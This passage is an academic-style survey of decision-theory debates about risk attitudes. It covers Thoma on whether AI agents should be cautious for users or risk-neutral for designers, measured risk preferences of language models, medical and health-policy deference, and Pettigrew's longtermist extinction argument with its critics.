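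Another difference is that Samuelson's colleague gave both answers himself, so Samuelson could accuse him of inconsistency. In Thoma's cases, the user never faces the hundred choices and the designer never faces just one, so neither is inconsistent. Thoma had approached the problem differently in the abstract that the Global Priorities Institute published for *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2020), where she began with people whose attitudes to small and large gambles conflict. Expected utility theory rules out the combination, she wrote, but does not determine which attitude they should change.

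### The costs of each answer

If the machine acts for its users, it should sometimes be cautious, and Thoma describes several ways to do this. Some philosophers want self-driving cars to have adjustable ethics settings, and she argues that these should include a setting for risk. Designers could instead survey people about single cases, or follow Lara Buchak's rule of assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude when someone's own is unknown. A reader of her LSE article objected that the individual point of view may not give a definite answer, since a person could permissibly go to either accident. Adjustable settings resolve this when there is one user to ask, but a public rescue centre serves a whole population.

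Thoma finds liberal neutrality the most promising argument for the low-level answer. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, so perhaps governments and technology companies should leave the decision to individuals. She is less persuaded by the objection that a compulsory setting would be paternalistic, because that objection assumes the choice belongs to the user, which is the point in dispute. Neutrality faces a similar difficulty in the lane change, where all the danger falls on people who had no say in the car's settings.

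Thoma also mentions that users are closer to the harm. They decide to switch the machine on, and they may witness an accident and have to live with the memory. Feeling responsible for a machine is a burden when one did not control its choices and would not have made them.

Under the low-level answer, more people will almost certainly die. In expectation, cautious programming leads to 50 more deaths in every hundred rescue decisions, and 100 more in every 100,000 lane changes. Designers who write cautious software for each user's sake have to disregard this overall loss of life, although they are the people who bring it about.

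The high-level answer avoids those deaths, but the machines will then make choices that many users would reject even after careful thought. It also gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make separately. Thoma does not say which answer is right, and in the LSE article she acknowledges that it may depend on the context.

### Sharing the responsibility

Many writers say that designers and users share responsibility for what such machines do. Thoma thinks the two cases make this harder to defend. If cautious cars cause many additional deaths in total, it seems unfair to blame the total on designers who were faithfully carrying out users' wishes. And if a risk-neutral rescue centre repeatedly saves nobody when it could have saved someone, it seems unfair to blame a local user for a rule that makes sense only across many cases. Negotiation between designers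 and users does not help, because they would first have to agree on whether they were discussing one case or a hundred thousand.

Thoma's argument relies on the principle that anyone who will be held responsible for a choice has a claim to have it framed from their own position. One could reply that the designer is responsible for the rule and the user for deciding to switch the machine on. Thoma considers part of this reply. She grants that users may know how the machine will behave when they deploy it, but thinks it is still natural for them to resist blame for a feature that only public safety as a whole could justify.

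Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, are more optimistic about shared responsibility, which they see as a way to ensure that somebody answers for what an AI agent does. But one of their examples, though not about attitudes to risk, shows that sharing responsibility can leave the person nearest an accident with the blame for design decisions made by others. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the United States. The company had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car alerted its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors charged only the supervisor.

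### Correlated cases and rare ones

Thoma's totals depend on the rescues being independent of one another. If one hidden fact decides all hundred rescues, the risky rule has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. This is the same as the single choice, but with a hundred times as much at stake. Zhao makes the same point about Samuelson's bet, arguing that nobody who refuses it once would accept a hundred copies that all depend on the same toss.

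Partial correlation can be nearly as damaging. Suppose the rescue software estimates a 50% chance of success, but the true chance is either 20% in every case or 80% in every case, and the designer has no idea which. Over a hundred cases, the risky rule will save either about 60 people or about 240. It still has about a one-half chance of doing worse than the safe rule, and adding more cases will not reduce that chance. The risky rule still has the higher expected total, but it is no longer almost certain to do better, as Thoma's conclusion requires. Machines that run the same software are likely to share some of their errors, so designers cannot assume independence.

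The number of cases matters for users too. Thoma notes that a low-level agent who often faces the same risky choice may have reason to be risk neutral even from her own point of view. A hospital that uses a nursing robot every day might be in that position. Thoma's two cases differ because they are rare for any individual and the stakes are high. By the same reasoning, the designer of a machine for a one-off emergency does not face a long series of such choices, so her position may be no different from the user's.

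### Would users accept the designers' rule?

Thoma argues that a cautious user would not endorse a risk-neutral setting. The setting makes a choice that the user would not have made, without changing the possible outcomes of her own case or their probabilities. The rescue centre differs in this respect from a traffic jam, where a common rule improves each driver's own journey.

Zhao gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose many moderately cautious people each face one such decision. Each prefers the safe option in her own case, but would much rather have everyone take the risk than have everyone play safe. If they all act on the first preference, they end up with the overall result they all like less. Zhao concludes that each should follow the rule she would want everyone to follow, because anyone who departs from it claims an exemption she would not grant to others. If Zhao is right, users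 have a reason of their own to accept the designers' rule. But by the same reasoning, a human coordinator should take the risk, whereas Thoma thinks the coordinator may play safe.

Whether Thoma or Zhao is right about users depends on what users care about. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible, no matter whose car is involved, fits Zhao's description. Thoma herself said in the Oxford seminar that we can think of everyone as sharing an interest in minimising fatalities. But someone who cares especially about what her own car does in her name can want a cautious car for herself and risk-neutral cars for everyone else, although Zhao would call this asking for special treatment.

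Zhao's argument covers fewer cases than Thoma's because it excludes options that break moral constraints, including constraints on actively exposing people to harm. It clearly applies to the rescue centre, but may not apply to a car that steers into another car's path.

### Language models that act for users

Thoma wrote about machines with explicit objectives, but many AI agents are now language models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models menus of investments that differed in expected return and in how widely the returns varied. Every model was risk averse, though the degree varied by developer. Nobody had asked the models to be cautious, so designers who want risk neutrality cannot assume that training will produce it. However, the experiment concerned financial returns, and an agent can be cautious about money and still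 be risk neutral about value.

Other work suggests that these attitudes are fairly stable. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models keep their relative position when the type of task changes. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds distinct risk profiles. It recommends matching a model's profile to the task's risk tolerance, but leaves open who should set that tolerance.

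Clatterbuck and colleagues come closest to addressing Thoma's problem. They distinguish "proxy agents", which copy their users' attitudes to risk, from "off-the-shelf tools", whose attitudes the developers set or tightly limit. They list several compromises between full deference to the user and a single fixed attitude, such as deference within limits or a menu of agents with different attitudes. Users could choose from the menu using track records, such as the share of flights that each travel assistant's customers had missed. Users would then see something like the designer's totals before choosing.

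They also discuss repeated gambles, with an example much like Samuelson's. They argue that if AI agents let people make such choices far more often, cautious people may begin to act more like expected utility maximisers. Separately, they warn that a few companies may in effect take over decisions that millions of people used to make. Thoma's problem combines these two points, but they do not connect them to ask whether an agent should be cautious for its user when its developer faces the whole series of gambles. They cite her *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, but not her chapter on moral proxies.

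Anyone who prefers the low-level answer also needs a way to find out what users want and make the model comply. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that people's past behaviour and their descriptions of their own general attitude to risk are more reliable guides than their choices between hypothetical lotteries. Because this information is coarse, they suggest that sorting users into a few preset classes may work better than training a model to imitate each person.

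Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model until its choices closely matched the attitudes to risk they had specified. They also point out that when many delegated choices are made in one market, a model's attitude to risk affects how the market allocates resources. Thoma's cases are independent of one another and leave out this market-wide concern.

Telling an agent how cautious to be is a cruder method. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests models in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. In the standard version, bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them, whatever their attitude to risk. When the researchers told models to be risk averse, the average underbid grew from 2.67 to 4.71. A user who told such an agent to be more cautious would lose auctions she should have won, without being any safer.

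## Taking risks for other people, including people in the far future

Doctors, relatives and officials take risks for other people too, often without knowing how cautious those people would want them to be. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma starts with a patient who has a life-threatening condition and values every remaining year of life equally. One treatment will certainly shorten her life by 2 years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The second loses fewer years on average, 1.8 against 2, but a cautious patient could reasonably choose the first. With the risk function r(p) = p², the second treatment scores −18 + 0.9² × 18 = −3.42, which is worse than the first treatment's −2.

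Now suppose a doctor must choose for her. The doctor may agree with her about every probability and the value of each year, and still not know which treatment to pick. Thoma considers three policies. The doctor might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, whoever holds it. Morality might instead require one particular attitude of everyone who chooses for others, such as risk neutrality. Or the doctor might have to defer to the patient's own attitude.

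### Buchak, Bovens and Hecht

Lara Buchak thinks that when we take risks for a patient, we should use the patient's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her reason is that people could fault us for gambling on their behalf, but not for being cautious within reason. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that she suggests the most cautious reasonable attitude is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. With r(p) = p², the ratio is three to one.

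Thoma points out that Buchak's 2017 paper does not explain this asymmetry. Buchak later argued that making a risky choice for someone is like distributing benefits among that person's possible future selves, which gives us a reason to protect the worst off. But then we would have the same reason to be careful with a patient we know to be bold, whereas Buchak's rule tells us to defer to that patient. The comparison is still central to Buchak's view. In the abstract of a conference talk, Buchak (2026) argues for a tight connection between taking risks for another person and distributing benefits and burdens across people.

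The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks a doctor who knows a patient's attitude to risk may still reasonably be more cautious than the patient would be, because the doctor would feel responsible for a bad result. Thoma replies that if the doctor may choose which attitude to risk to apply, it is unclear why only extra caution should be allowed. Hecht (2021) argues that when a patient's attitude is unknown, a gamble may be permissible if it offers her a chance of a minimally decent life that she would not otherwise have.

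People's actual behaviour doesn't settle the matter. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis that found little relation between the choices people make for others and their predictions of what those others would choose. People are also not consistently more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves.

### Thoma's test for deference

Thoma suggests asking first why we defer to people about anything, and then whether that reason covers their attitudes to risk. The answer depends on whether those attitudes are among a person's ends or only ways of pursuing them.

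Suppose the doctor gives a cautious patient the risky treatment and, by luck, she loses no years of life. If she valued safety for its own sake, the doctor still deprived her of something she wanted. The usual reasons for respecting her values then apply to her caution too. Her caution helps determine what is good for her, and overriding it would be as disrespectful as overriding her view of which illnesses are worst.

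If the patient's caution was only a way to get more years of life, she got everything she wanted. The doctor pursued her ends in a permissible way that she would not have chosen. Thoma concludes that anyone who defers to patients only to do what is good for them has no reason to defer here.

Respect for autonomy might still be a reason to defer to people's attitudes to risk, but Thoma doubts it. She imagines a shopper who always takes the left of two equally good heads of lettuce. Handing him the one on the right wouldn't wrong him. Attitudes to risk may matter more than this habit, since they can be part of someone's character or express a decision about how to live. But a cautious person might be happy to have a bolder one act for her. The case for deference is therefore strong on one account of risk attitudes but doubtful on the other, which Buchak holds even though she defends deference.

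### Risk neutrality in health policy

Health agencies face this choice on a large scale. They usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a year in full health. The weights come from asking people how they value different states of health. The agencies then compare treatments by expected QALYs, whatever the public's attitude to risk. In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* (2025), Thoma calls this "pure risk paternalism" and argues that it has no good justification.

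Risk aversion can change which medical treatment ranks higher. Thoma describes a 1997 study of treatments for an enlarged prostate in an otherwise healthy 70-year-old man. Surgery had the higher expected quality-adjusted life years, but watchful waiting ranked higher once the researchers assumed mild to moderate risk aversion, because surgery carried immediate dangers.

Officials can reply that individual risks cancel out across a population. In Thoma's example, one treatment gives each patient 2 QALYs for certain and another gives a 50% chance of 5. For 10,000 patients, the first yields 20,000 QALYs and the second about 25,000, with almost no chance of yielding fewer than the first. Thoma accepts the arithmetic but denies that it settles which treatment officials should choose. She argues that every patient might prefer the first, that health is valuable mainly to the individuals who have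 it, and that an official who looks only at the total treats patients as "mere vessels for health".

This answer is firmer than the one Thoma gave about artificial agents, where she left open whether they should act for users or designers. This may be because each patient bears the whole gamble herself, whereas the rescue centre chooses between different people at two accidents.

Thoma thinks long-run arguments like her own are the strongest case for requiring risk neutrality, but she doubts that they apply to serious illness, because few people face many life-changing treatments.

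The two papers are consistent, though the second goes further. In the first, Thoma finds the case for deference doubtful if attitudes to risk are only ways of pursuing ends. In the second, she grants that an agency might then be free to use any permissible attitude, but argues that it would still need a reason to pick risk neutrality, and that without one, deference is the least arbitrary default. She recommends measuring people's attitudes to risk, or at least reporting the risks that individual patients face and leaving more decisions to them and their doctors.

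### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

The interests of people who do not exist yet are central to longtermism, the view that improving the far future, including by preventing human extinction, is among the most important things we can do. Buchak applies her rule to these people. She says that because we can't know their attitudes to risk, decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious, and she uses this to support strong action on climate change.

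Richard Pettigrew draws a more disturbing conclusion. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a donor who can give to a Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction, or to a Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity. The donor can also do nothing. Pettigrew measures value in years of extremely happy human life and assumes four possible futures:

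| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Either donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion. A gift to the Happy Future Fund therefore makes the long happy future more likely by about 1 in 10 billion. Because that future is worth so much, the gift adds about a billion happy years in expectation, so a risk-neutral donor should make it.

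A moderately cautious donor should not give to the Happy Future Fund. A donor with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, for example, would regard a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird as about as good as a guarantee of seeing 35. For this donor, the long happy future gets a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The long miserable future gets 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5, or about 15 in 100 million, so it counts almost five times as much as the happy one even though it is a hundred times less likely. The gift to the Happy Future Fund therefore lowers risk-weighted expected utility by about 9 million, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. This donor is well within Buchak's limits, since they care less than twice as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half.

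Pettigrew finds that the ranking stays the same under large changes in the probability of extinction. But with his other figures unchanged, it reverses for exponents below about 1.41. It also reverses with an exponent of 1.5 if the probability of the miserable future is 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely.

The argument so far applies only to cautious donors, so Pettigrew modifies Buchak's rule to extend it to everyone. He imagines that the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back, but he thinks the leader should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could harm a group, we should combine the members' attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. If most future people will be cautious, even a bold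 donor may have to choose cautiously for them. Pettigrew says he does not know what to conclude from this, and he does not urge anyone to support extinction. He expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject longtermists' assumptions about value or their consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters morally.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that a donor who fears a miserable future has better options than hastening extinction, such as working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Whatever her attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it makes a middling or happy future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They also argue that realistic ways to hasten extinction, such as building weapons for a great-power war, could leave survivors in a worse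 world and so make the miserable future more likely. These objections answer the recommendation to hasten extinction, but a cautious donor could still decline to fund its prevention.

### Whose attitudes, if the population can change?

Pettigrew combines everyone's attitudes into one risk function and applies it to total welfare. Mogensen thinks that respecting people's attitudes instead requires first working out how good the gamble is for each person by her own risk function, and then combining the results.

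He shows the difference with two people who have the Allais preferences. One plan gives the first person a certain $1 million and the second a 10% chance of $5 million. The other gives the first person the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing and the second an 11% chance of $1 million. Both people prefer the first plan. But if a single ticket draw determines both people's prizes, each ticket produces the same pair of prizes under either plan, and the plans differ only in who gets which prize. Someone who cares only about total welfare must therefore be indifferent between the plans, while someone who respects the two people's attitudes should choose the first.

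Pettigrew replied that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected, because morality may already settle how to value outcomes. Mogensen answers that a duty to justify that choice to them would still come from respect for persons, not from the goodness of outcomes. He cites Thoma's paper for the point that deference is hard to explain if only good outcomes matter and attitudes to risk are not about outcomes. The longtermists Pettigrew addressed in his second argument are consequentialists, so they can reject its main premise. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use an almost identical pair of plans to question deference itself. They think the best response is to deny that a person's attitude to risk reflects what is in her interest.

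Mogensen's own method also fails when the population can vary. To calculate how good a gamble is for someone, we need to know her welfare in every outcome, but she has no level of welfare in outcomes where she never exists. Mogensen finds assigning her zero in those outcomes as odd as giving logic a temperature. Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid this problem, but it would leave out nearly everyone in the far future.

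A third possibility is to evaluate the gamble for each possible population, on the assumption that this population exists, and then combine the scores using the risk function. Mogensen gives a case in which adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome lowers the gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.56. The cause is the problem with merging outcomes that Thoma and Weisberg described. Mogensen knows of no method that respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies.

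Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find another difficulty, from the non-identity problem. Many of our choices affect which people will exist, and so which attitudes to risk they will have. In their example, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who will have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life and will grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting, while the risk-loving child's favours the earlier gamble. So whichever child she has, deferring to that child's attitude implies that she should have had the other.

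If she judges each option by the risk attitude of the child it would produce, she may have to choose one that is worse for her child in every outcome. Suppose she is choosing where to live, and her child will face the same gamble in either place. A child raised in the city centre will be bold, and one raised in the suburbs will be cautious and slightly better off however the gamble turns out. The gamble scores better by the bold child's standards, so by this rule she should move to the city. Pettigrew had suggested that we can at least avoid a risk if every possible population would reject it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold.

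### Does a long view favour taking risks?

In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, H. Orri Stefánsson argues that officials who take a long view should often accept risks they would refuse in isolation, which is almost the opposite of Buchak's conclusion about caution. He uses "longtermism" for any policy of taking the long-term perspective, a weaker view than the one Pettigrew discusses.

His first argument extends the reasoning about Samuelson's bet to public policy. An official who expects many favourable gambles over the years should accept each one, even if she would refuse it on its own, provided that the gambles are independent and she can commit to accepting them all.

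The second argument, inspired by Thoma and Weisberg's work, requires no such commitment. Suppose the official considers a single gamble with an even chance of losing 1 unit of welfare or gaining 2. She expects the future to contain about 100 units but thinks the total could be anywhere from −5 to 205. In Stefánsson's example, with r(p) = p², the future scores 62.03 without the gamble and 62.27 with it, so she accepts. If she were certain of 100 units, she would refuse, because the gamble would lower the score from 100 to 99.75. As with Wilkinson's coin tosses, the uncertainty she already faces makes a small extra risk matter less.

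Stefánsson limits both arguments to policies whose harm stays small compared with what the official expects overall. A reform must be reversible if it goes wrong. His example is Sweden, which opened state-funded education to private companies in the 1990s. Most experts now consider the results harmful, he says, but the companies that profit from the system have lobbied to keep it.

He excludes extinction for a similar reason. If an official expects society to take a long run of favourable gambles, she has more to lose if it ends first. Taking a long view should therefore make her more averse to extinction, as long as she expects the future to go well. Pettigrew's cautious donor gives so much weight to the miserable future that she does not see survival as a favourable prospect.

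### What Thoma's arguments imply about extinction

Thoma commented on a draft of Stefánsson's chapter, but she appears to have published no paper, talk or interview on longtermism, so any application of her arguments to extinction is an inference. The mid-2026 lists of her work from PhilPeople and the University of Bayreuth include nothing with longtermism in the title. The nearest work is *Time for Caution* (2021), which raises a challenge for precautionary principles. These principles call for action once a possible harm is likely and severe enough, and they appeal partly because they seem to discourage procrastination.

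Thoma's long-run argument does little to help longtermists who want to show that cautious people should be risk neutral about extinction. The argument depends on many small, independent gambles whose results largely cancel out, but humanity has only one future, and the stakes are as large as they could be. Even if a donor gave to the Happy Future Fund a thousand times, every gift would bear on the same outcome, so good and bad results could not offset each other. If Thoma doubts that long-run arguments apply to treatments that people face once or twice in a lifetime, she has at least as much reason to doubt that they apply to extinction.

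Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give an example in which a risk-averse person's preference depends on whether the risks are independent. They imagine two inhabited planets that will either both become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias. If each utopia is worth 100 and each dystopia −100, someone with r(p) = p² gives the prospect a score of −4 and would prefer both planets to be empty, which scores 0. If the two planets' fates were independent, the score would be about 13.6, and she would want both civilisations to continue. Thoma's argument could therefore matter if humanity were one of many civilisations with independent prospects, but it does not help someone who is considering humanity alone.

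Her test for deference counts against Pettigrew's attempt to extend his conclusion from cautious donors to everyone. He relies on REU theory, in which attitudes to risk are ways of pursuing ends. On that account, we could do what is good for future people without adopting their caution. If their caution were one of their ends, we would have a stronger reason to respect it, but Pettigrew would then have to count it as part of what makes their lives go well, and his model does not. Thoma's fallback in health policy, which is to defer when there is no better default, is also hard to use here. A health agency can ask patients about their attitudes, but there is no settled group of future people to defer to when our choice affects who they will be.

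None of this answers Pettigrew's first argument, which relies only on the donor's own attitude to risk. If Thoma's permissive view of rationality extends to moral choices, a cautious donor may decline to fund extinction prevention and a risk-neutral donor may fund it, even if they agree on every probability and how good each future would be.
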